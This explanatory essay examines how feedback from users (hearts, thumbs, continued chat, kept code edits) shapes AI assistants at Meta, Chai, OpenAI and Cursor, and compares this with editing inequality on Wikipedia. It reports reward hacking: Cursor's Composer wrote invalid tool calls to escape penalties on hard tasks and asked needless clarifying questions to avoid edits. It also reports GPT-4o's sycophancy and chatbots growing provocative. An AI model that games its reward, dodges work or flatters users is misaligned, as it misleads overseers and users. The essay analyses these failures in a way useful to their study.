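The number $\gamma$ measures how much voters reward length. LMArena estimates it together with the models' strengths, then ranks models by strength alone. It can separate the two because each model writes answers of different lengths, and the votes can be used to estimate how its chance of winning changes with length. LMArena introduced the correction in August 2024, with similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and made it the default in May 2025.

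Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes 600 tokens and the other 300. The fraction in the formula is then one third. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the model with longer replies wins 57% of the votes and, without the correction, would score about 52 points higher on the site's scale. The correction would make their scores equal if there were enough votes on other models to estimate $\gamma$.

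The correction applies equally to padding and useful detail, so it also removes credit for answers that are better because they are longer. Because $\gamma$ is an average over votes, frequent voters influence it more. If they like long answers more than others do, $\gamma$ will be higher than it would be if each voter counted equally, and the ranking will penalise wordy models more.

Correcting a leaderboard for length leaves the votes unchanged, so a model trained on the raw votes will still learn the voters' preference for longer answers. The same correction is also harder to make in a reward model. Chatbot Arena gives each model a single strength score, which cannot vary with the length of a particular answer. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn to reward length in its main score even if the developer adds a separate term for length.

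## Meta AI and Chai: training on reactions and continued conversation

Most published training experiments on user feedback use research datasets such as WildChat and PRISM. Meta is one of the few companies that have described what happened when they trained a live assistant on their own users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI, the company's general chat assistant, to earn more hearts. Users give a heart by pressing and holding a response and picking the heart emoji. The researchers call hearts an implicit signal, although hearts are explicit feedback.

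### How Meta trained on hearts

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues still preferred hearts to thumbs, because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of the responses they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

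The researchers built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because at 0.1% a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the response got a heart. They trained a small Llama model to predict the label. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

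They then used this reward model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety using paid annotators' judgements, to train a larger Llama model. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the one with the highest combined score. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions of the assistant to compare.

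### What the assistant learned

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
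| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

The helpfulness scores come from the helpfulness reward model, which rated answers to a fixed set of prompts, so they don't measure what users in the live test thought. Han and colleagues describe the drops as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores have a meaning in the Bradley–Terry model. Those differences show a real but modest loss of helpfulness. If two answers differ by 0.25, as the first and last versions did on average, the model predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. For a difference of 0.07, it predicts 52%.

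The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The assistant learned this pattern, and both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many responses with a question such as "How can I help you further?" The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for example when a user typed gibberish.

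Answer length barely changed, but this doesn't mean that people who give hearts are indifferent to length. The team knew that training can exaggerate even a slight preference for longer answers, so before training began they made sure that the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10). The scores therefore reflected little of any length preference users had.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had also been most common in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that the tastes of people who react can influence a deployed assistant. It is less clear how much those tastes affect the responses everyone else gets, since Han and colleagues don't report whether the tone also changed for practical requests, such as asking for a recipe.

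### Who gave the hearts

Each training example is one response, so a user who gives fifty hearts can supply fifty positive examples. Han and colleagues mention no cap or weighting by user, and they don't report how many hearts each user gave. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 hearts require about 100 million messages. Many people must have sent those messages, but a much smaller group could have given the hearts.

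People who never give hearts have no influence on which answers this reward model prefers, however much they use the assistant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 equally active users never give hearts, while the other 100 give them to 2% of warm answers and 1% of plain answers. Across all users, warm answers get a heart 0.2% of the time and plain answers 0.1%. The reward model therefore scores warm answers higher, even if all 900 prefer plain ones. Weighting by user wouldn't help, because the labels from those 900 are the same for both kinds of answer. When a signal is this rare, differences in how readily people react may matter more than differences in how much they use the assistant.

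How far to trust the live test also depends on how many people gave the hearts. At a heart rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% gain is about 97 extra hearts. A few users who often give hearts could have supplied them. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for this gain, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 3.4% of the time if the two versions were equally likely to receive hearts. Their calculation treats the million prompts as independent. But they assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and one person's reactions tend to be similar, so a hundred prompts from one person provide less information than a hundred from different people.

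Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per user. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if one person's reactions are no more alike than reactions from different people, and 1 if each person always reacts in the same way. For rare reactions, even a small $\rho$ implies large differences between people. For example, $\rho$ would be about 0.05 if 2% of users gave hearts to 5% of the responses they received and nobody else gave any.

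Han and colleagues report neither number, but as an illustration, five prompts per user and a $\rho$ of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1.2. The p-value for the smaller gain would then rise from 0.034 to about 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 28% gain would remain highly significant.

That calculation assumes everyone sends five prompts. If some people send far more than others, $m$ should be $\sum m_i^2/\sum m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of prompts from user $i$. This equals the total number of prompts divided by the effective number of users. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, where 2% supplied 80% of the events, the average was also about five events per user, but $m$ would be 161. The design effect would then be about 9, and even the 28% gain would have a p-value of about 0.05. Activity in Meta's test may have been much more even. The company could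 check by recalculating the uncertainty from its records with users, instead of prompts, as the unit.

### Rewarding people who keep talking

Training on heart reactions led Meta AI to wrap up conversations. Other developers have trained chatbots to keep conversations going, by treating a user's next message as a sign that the last response was good. An early example is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on what Chai's users did after each response. The chatbot wrote several candidates for each new response, usually four, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

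In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test with new users compared three versions of the reward model with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't regenerate the response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
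| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The model that predicted whether the user would keep the response rather than regenerate it improved retention twice as much. Retention counts each returning user once, however much they type.

The training data had one row for each chatbot response, so long conversations counted for more. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These figures imply that the longest 1.2% of conversations contained at least twice as many messages in total as the shortest half. A few very long conversations could swing the average, and Irvine and colleagues left out conversations of more than 100 messages when they measured mean length. They describe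 no such limit for the training data.

Long conversations also make responses look better than they are. Suppose a talkative person replies to 98% of a chatbot's responses and a casual visitor replies to half. On average, the talkative person's conversation will contain 50 responses, of which 49 count as good and one as bad. The visitor's will contain two, one good and one bad. The talkative person therefore supplies 25 times as many examples, nearly all of them positive. If talkative people prefer a certain kind of character, that character's typical responses will appear successful, even if these people would have kept talking to any character.

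The reward model's input includes the preceding conversation, so it can partly adjust for differences between users. Side-by-side comparisons do this more reliably, because the same person judges both answers. To test how much is lost without comparisons, Han and colleagues randomly dropped one answer from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy fell by only 3%, which shows that unpaired labels can work. But because they dropped answers at random, the well-liked ones didn't come mostly from one kind of person, as they might in an app. The test therefore doesn't cover the case where generous or talkative people receive different answers from everyone else.

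Favoring responses that get replies can also make a chatbot more provocative. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They trained several models, each with a different measure of a good response, to choose among 20 candidates. Choosing the response most likely to get a reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges did not prefer these responses to the original chatbot's. Choosing responses likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words lowered the controversial share to 8.5%, and judges preferred these responses to the original chatbot's.

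The published percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 responses. With samples that small, the increase in controversial responses could be partly chance, though the decrease is less likely to be. Still, it makes sense that a model rewarded for replies would learn to provoke them, since an angry correction counts as a reply just as an eager question does.

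Meta has since used these signals more cautiously. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether users of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger would leave hearts, thumbs or written feedback, and whether they would continue within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward and, of the predictions, used only those for continuing and thumbs-up to help select training examples.

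They also balanced the training conversations. No character could supply more than 3% of them, and at least 10% had to be first turns. They included both short and long conversations, partly for "power user retention". They list no limit on how much one user could contribute. The cap on characters limits how much a person devoted to one character can contribute, but someone who talks to thirty characters could still appear many times.

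Nie and colleagues measured success in two ways that treat heavy users differently. Engagement breadth is the share of periods in which a person used the product, averaged over people, so each person can contribute at most 100%. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product. If that amount is the number of messages, one person who sends 100 more has the same effect as 100 people who each send one more. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the version before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. A gain in depth could mean that most people chatted a little more or that a few chatted much more.

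### Emotional use among heavy users

Hearts are most common in companionship and other emotional conversations. If heavy users have more of these conversations, they probably give more hearts per message as well as sending more messages. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in 2025 but did not look at hearts or thumbs.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with randomly chosen users of the same feature. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. Automated classifiers checked for cues such as affection, requests for support, and pet names. Every kind of cue was more common among heavy users, and some were more than twice as common.

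But most heavy users rarely talked this way. Among about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English, the typical person showed a given cue in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. Most cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in over half of conversations. The researchers ranked people by how often each cue appeared, so the top tenth are the most emotional heavy users, not necessarily the most active. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with MIT, likewise concludes that emotional use is rare overall and, even among heavy users, limited to a small group.

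These were also heavy users of voice conversations specifically, so someone who types programming questions all day could be among ChatGPT's heaviest users and not be in the study. In an earlier sample, most of the cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but one averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT showed more emotional cues. By the end, they were also lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, after adjustment for their starting scores.

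The trial randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, but let them choose how long to talk. It therefore can't show whether long use made people lonelier or whether people who were becoming lonelier used ChatGPT more. The direction matters less for a reward model, because if the people who talk most are lonelier and more attached to the chatbot on average, weighting feedback by activity gives extra influence to people with an unusual need for warmth.

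Together with Meta's results, this makes it plausible that a small, emotionally engaged group of heavy users supplies a large share of hearts. Nobody has published a breakdown of hearts by how much people use the product, which would be direct evidence. Heavy users as a whole seem unlikely to pull an assistant towards companionship, since most of those in OpenAI's study showed little interest in it.

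### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

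Automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. It began rolling it back on 28 April, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

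Neither statement includes information about who clicked the thumbs. Heavy users may have supplied most of the clicks, but that would explain the flattery only if they liked agreeable answers more than light users did. The episode shows that approval clicks can make a widely used assistant behave worse, but it provides no evidence that heavy users were responsible.

Thumbs ratings of Claude suggest a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common in the rated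 data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, which could produce this trend even if each person behaved as before.

A general taste for flattery is probably too simple an explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices between answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset of paid workers' choices from Anthropic, but only 1.5 points in a dataset that sampled people from five countries. Some of this preference is harmless, because agreement is the right response when the user is correct.

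The gap also depended on the user and the claim. It was 17.2 points when Chatbot Arena visitors made an unverifiable claim and seemed hostile to disagreement, and 5.3 points when they made such a claim but seemed open to disagreement. When visitors who seemed open made a false claim, it was −3.5 points, meaning they tended to choose the answer that agreed with them less. If heavy users are less open to disagreement than light users, weighting feedback by activity could amplify the preference for agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged openness from the conversation and did not measure how much each person used the site, so their results can't show whether heavy users are less open.

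Heavy users might also receive more agreeable answers. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a short description of the user just before the question. With the description, the models wrongly agreed about 7 percentage points more often on average, and the rate rose in all 14. People who use an assistant every day give it more to remember, so they may be rating a more flattering assistant than newcomers are. A developer comparing the two groups' ratings would have to separate that difference from any difference in taste.

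## Cursor: training on kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups

When a chat assistant writes code, the code goes into files that the user either keeps or changes, which leaves a clearer trace than a heart or another message. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, made for software developers rather than for general chat. The company has described its training on user behaviour in unusual detail. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought it, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The training described here took place before the name change.

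### One event for every suggestion

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a developer's next change. It runs whenever the developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on developers' reactions to these suggestions.

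They use a policy gradient method. The model's behaviour is partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes shows nothing. Each outcome gets a number, called a reward. Training makes the model more likely to repeat actions that earned a positive reward and less likely to repeat those that earned a negative one. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion's expected reward is

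$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

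Each update to the model adds up the evidence from every suggestion:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}R_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{ij}\mid s_{ij})$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $N$ is the total number of suggestions, $s_{ij}$ is the code user $i$ was working on, $a_{ij}$ is the model's suggestion and $R_{ij}$ is the reward. The last factor is the change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that would make that suggestion more likely. As in a reward model's loss, each user counts once per event, so a developer who sees 400 suggestions a day has 100 times the weight of one who sees four.

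Suppose one developer sees a certain kind of suggestion 400 times and accepts 30% of them, while 20 occasional users see it four times each and accept 10%. Together they accept 128 of 480, or 27%, which is just above the threshold. The model therefore learns to keep showing it to all 21 people, although 20 of them reject it 90% of the time. If each user counted equally, the average would be 11% and the model would learn to show nothing. The surrounding code may help the model distinguish the developer from the occasional users, but only if their code differs.

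The rule for what counts as a rejection can also work against some users. Cursor has not published its rule, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under that rule, a beginner who needs 12 seconds to understand a suggestion would count as rejecting it.

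### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits the code. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on a large set of simulated coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) points out that a user is harder to simulate than a computer, and describes how Cursor also trains Composer on real use.

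Cursor releases a version of the model, records how people respond to its work in the editor, and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because a policy gradient should use data from the model being trained, and after several updates the model may no longer behave as it did when users reacted.

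Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two ways Cursor measures user responses when it tests changes to the software around its models. The first is the fraction of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. A request for the next feature suggests that the code worked, and a pasted error report suggests that it didn't. Satisfied developers therefore leave more evidence of their satisfaction than satisfied chat users do.

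Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model. Edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses took 10.3% less time. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the statistical uncertainty, or whether they averaged over edits or people.

These gains show that the training changed the kind of behaviour it targeted. They are weaker evidence of better code, because code also stays in place when nobody checks it. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that over one later month, the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40%. Users can also overestimate how much a tool helps them, which leaves them no reason to complain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* covers a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers, most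 of them using Cursor with older models, took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

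Suppose success receives a reward of 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. A genuine attempt then averages −0.4, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls are left out of the calculation, so training doesn't discourage them and their share of the model's behaviour grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then receive −1, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

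The second failure was that Composer asked too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request instead. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize unnecessary ones. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

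Tab also scores 0 when it does nothing. That works as intended because the developer just keeps typing, but a developer who has asked Composer for a new feature is still waiting for it. Weighting users differently would not have fixed either problem, since the penalties were missing for everyone.

### Who supplies the feedback

Use of Cursor is very uneven. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Topoleski finds in *CFOs and the new economics of AI* that developers at the 99th percentile produced 46 times as many AI-assisted lines of code a day as the median active user. The Gini coefficients for spending, tokens and AI-generated code were all higher than any country's Gini coefficient for income.

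Feedback may be less concentrated among heavy users than tokens are. About 90% of Cursor's tokens are input, such as existing code, and a model can read a lot of input without the user reacting to anything. Heavy users also tend to supervise several agents at once. Hollick found that 86.6% of the most engaged users had started an agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. Someone who watches three agents may write fewer follow-ups for each. Rewards for kept edits probably track lines of code more closely, and users differ greatly in how many lines they produce.

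Some heavy use doesn't reach Composer's training. Topoleski reports that 84% of "power users" work with several models each week, and their reactions to a competitor's model are not feedback on Composer. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* also rules out training on data from anyone who has Privacy Mode on, a setting that organisations can enforce for all their staff. According to Equal Experts' *Cursor*, Privacy Mode was automatic for business accounts in mid-2025, while people on free and Pro plans had to turn it on themselves. The training data is therefore likely to under-represent developers at large companies, as training data for chat assistants does.

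Neither of Cursor's posts on training mentions a cap or weighting by user, or how much feedback the busiest users supply. Cursor may balance users without having said so. The five-hour cycle would make that harder, because giving everyone equal weight within each cycle would still favour people who appear in more cycles. A developer active in 40 cycles a month would count 20 times as much as one active in two. To remove the difference, Cursor would have to track each person's activity across cycles.

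GitHub doesn't disclose any balancing either, but its users influence the model less directly. To build a Copilot model that suggests a developer's next edit, GitHub trained it on editing sessions recorded from internal volunteers, then trained it further with a large model grading the suggestions. It tests the best candidates on a small percentage of real requests and compares how often people accept or hide suggestions. If GitHub samples requests evenly, developers who make more requests count for more in these tests. Their reactions help GitHub choose which finished model to release, whereas reactions to Cursor's Tab change the model's weights.

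GitHub also found that developers disagreed about how often the model should offer suggestions. Some thought it offered them too readily, while others wanted them immediately and continuously. GitHub concluded that there was "no universal preference" and is exploring a version that adapts to each developer. For now, everyone shares a default, and the November release showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the previous model, even to developers who wanted more.

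### A product meant for heavy users

Weighting users by how active they are is easier to defend in a specialised tool than in a general assistant. Cursor most needs to satisfy people who program all day, and changes that made it easier for occasional users but slower for professionals would make it a worse tool. Jackson and colleagues present learning from "specific populations" as an advantage over training on generic benchmarks, and they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work.

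Choosing whose feedback to train on is separate from choosing how much weight to give each person. Suppose a bank has a version of Composer trained on feedback from its 500 engineers, and 10 of them produce most of that feedback. Weighting by activity would mainly teach the model what those 10 want. The bank could instead count all 500 equally and still have a specialised model.

The defence also assumes that the product should suit the people who produce the most code. Gergely reports that the median user generates about 700 lines a week with Cursor and the top 1% around 30,000 to 40,000. He asks whether this top group mostly starts new projects, avoids existing libraries or uses tokens to climb leaderboards. An engineer who maintains an old payment system is just as much a professional customer, but may supply far fewer edits because each changed line needs care.

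Another reason Hollick gives for learning from heavy users is that they may offer "an early view" of how everyone else will use agents. This is possible, since agents are improving quickly and new ways of working can spread. But the comparison covers different people over the same four weeks, so it can't show that light users are moving in the same direction. Hicke and Tomlinson found little such movement among Bing Copilot users.

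The defence also doesn't cover models with a wider purpose. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model for finance, legal work and other computer tasks as well as programming, trained partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Professional programmers are not the intended customers for all of those tasks. Cursor doesn't say whether it used kept edits or follow-ups as rewards for Grok 4.5, so it is unclear how much programmers' preferences could have influenced the model.

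### Beginners and people who leave

Even within programming, a beginner may need Composer to ask a question before it edits, while an experienced developer can spot a wrong assumption in an edit and correct it. Cursor's fix to the reward stabilised how often Composer edits code across all users, but a rate that suits heavy users could mean that it asks beginners too few questions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes a penalty for effort in simulated training that includes the length of the final message, so an explanation that a beginner would find useful reduces the model's reward.

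Cursor separately tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when someone only asks a question. But CursorBench, part of the check before each release, comes from sessions of Cursor's own engineering team (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). Its typical task changes 181 lines of code. A new version could get worse at helping beginners and still do well on CursorBench. Cursor has not published a comparison of what beginners and heavy users want from Composer, so the size of the problem is unknown.

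People may also stop using the tool if it works badly for them. Suppose 100 experts send 100 follow-ups each a month, and 100 beginners send 10 each. Among the experts and half of the beginners, 10% of follow-ups are dissatisfied. The tool works badly for the other half of the beginners, and 70% of their follow-ups are dissatisfied.

| Share of follow-ups that are dissatisfied | Before the unhappy beginners leave | After they leave |
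|---|---|---|
| Each follow-up counts equally | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Each user counts equally | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The rate improves under both rules even though the model is no better and a quarter of the users have left. User weighting makes the problem much more visible, but only while the unhappy beginners remain. The same effect could distort a long A/B test if one version drove away more dissatisfied people than the other.

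Heavy users also leave, sometimes for reasons other than the model. Changkun, a developer who gave up Cursor, wrote that its shift towards a chat-centred interface invited comparison with Claude and Copilot. The edits such a user kept remain in the training data as successes, but the decision to leave produces no edit or follow-up. Cursor could measure these losses by tracking everyone who started in a given week, but its posts on training include no retention figures.

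## Wikipedia: what concentrated editing does to an encyclopedia

Companies that run AI assistants rarely publish how much of their feedback comes from their heaviest users. Wikipedia makes every edit public, along with the account or IP address behind it, so researchers can measure how much work a small group of editors does and how much of that work readers see. *Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024) reports that the English edition served 11 billion pages to 879 million devices in September 2023.

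### The 90-9-1 rule

The best-known claim about unequal participation online comes from Jakob Nielsen, a website usability specialist. In an October 2006 column, which Slade (2007) reproduces in *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*, Nielsen wrote that in most online communities 90% of users only read, 9% contribute a little and 1% make almost all the contributions.

None of Nielsen's evidence produces those three numbers. His strongest evidence comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Whittaker, Terveen and Hill had analysed 2.15 million messages from 659,450 people in 500 groups over six months. By Nielsen's account, 27% of the messages came from people who posted only once, and 25% came from the most active 3%. That is much less concentrated than his rule, and it can't show how many people only read, because it covers only those who posted.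 For Wikipedia, he divided the number of active contributors by the number of visitors from the United States alone. For Amazon, he looked at only one book, which had sold thousands of copies and had 12 reviews.

On Usenet, 19,000 frequent posters wrote about as many messages as 580,000 occasional ones, so weighting opinions by activity counted each frequent poster about 30 times as much as an occasional one. Nielsen thought it unfair to treat the two groups as equal halves of the community's opinion.

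One of his remedies was to make participation a side effect of use, as when a shop bases recommendations on what people buy. Implicit feedback from chat works the same way. It includes people who would never click a thumbs-up, although heavy users still leave more of it.

### Whether the elite was growing or shrinking

Studies of Wikipedia agree that edits are distributed very unequally among editors. *The elites and bourgeoisie* reports that Ortega and González-Barahona found in 2007 that about 90% of active editors made less than 10% of contributions, with a Gini coefficient of 0.936. The coefficient would have been only 0.80 if the busiest tenth had made exactly 90% of contributions and everyone within each group had contributed equally, so contributions must also have been very unequal within the busiest tenth. Ortega, González-Barahona and Robles (2008) compared the ten largest language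 editions and found that inequality tended to stabilize in the long run.

Kittur, Chi and colleagues (2007), in *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, seemed to find the opposite. They analysed 58 million revisions of the English edition up to July 2006. Administrators, experienced editors with extra powers, made 59% of edits at their peak in late 2002 but only 10% by 2006. The share from people with more than 10,000 edits fell from over half to about a fifth. The number of edits these people made kept rising for most of the period, but their share fell because the number of newcomers grew faster.

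Some of the fall is an artefact, because the study counts some future heavy editors as ordinary ones. Someone who joined in February 2006 could hardly have become an administrator or made 10,000 edits by July. But this artefact can't explain a decline that began in 2004.

One of Nielsen's figures also looks doubtful given their data. He wrote that Wikipedia's 1,000 most active people made about two-thirds of its edits. Two-thirds of 58 million edits would be about 39,000 per person, but the 967 administrators averaged 12,280 each and together made about a fifth of all edits.

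Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* that the very top editors were becoming more dominant. This is compatible with Kittur and colleagues' result because the two studies defined top editors differently. Kittur and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 10,000 edits, and the few hundred people above it become a smaller part of the whole as the site grows. Priedhorsky and colleagues used the top 0.1% of editors, a group that grows with the site and had reached about 4,200 people. They also measured something other than edits. A developer who tracks concentration among heavy users needs to decide whether "heavy" means a fixed amount of activity or a fixed fraction of users, since one group's share can fall while the other's rises as a product grows.

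Later studies still found high concentration. Suh and colleagues attributed 55% of edits to the top 1% of editors in 2009, according to an InformIT footnote. In *Wikipedia's 1%*, Bush reports on a Purdue University study which found that about 1% of editors produced most of the content from 2001 to 2010. The Purdue researchers describe a stable hierarchy in which individuals moved in and out of the elite. If the same is true of an assistant's heavy users, waiting for the current ones to leave won't remove their influence, because others with similar habits may replace them.

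These figures come from one very large project. Serrano, Arroyo and Hassan (2020) argue in *Participation Inequality in Wikis* that researchers have neglected small and medium-sized wikis, whose patterns may differ. An assistant built for one profession might be more like those wikis than like Wikipedia.

### Who makes the edits and who writes the text

Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales used to tell audiences that 524 people, or 0.7% of users, made over half of all edits, and that most other people contributed small corrections. In *Raw Thought, Raw Nerve*, Swartz describes testing this claim in 2006 with a program that counted how many letters of an article's current text came from each editor.

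Swartz first analyzed the article about the actor Alan Alda. Seven of its top ten contributors by number of edits had accounts, and five of those had made thousands of edits across the site. When he ranked contributors by how many of the letters they added were still in the article, only two of the top ten had accounts, and six had made fewer than 25 edits anywhere on Wikipedia. He concluded that outsiders write nearly all of the content, usually by adding a block of text in a single edit, and that insiders then make many small changes to it.

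Swartz extended the count to about 200 articles and investigated three serious exceptions, each of which seemed to have one main author. One had translated the article from German, another had merged several existing pages, and the third had pasted in text from other websites. Counting surviving text can clearly credit the wrong person. Swartz describes checking only the articles that contradicted his theory, so an outsider who pasted in someone else's text would have looked like a genuine author in the articles that supported it.

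Priedhorsky and colleagues added readers to the calculation. Their measure, the persistent word view, gives an editor one point each time someone views a page containing a word the editor wrote. An editor's score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{w} v_w$$

where the sum runs over the words the editor added and $v_w$ is the number of page views while word $w$ was in place. Editors who restore deleted text earn nothing for it, and the original writers start earning again.

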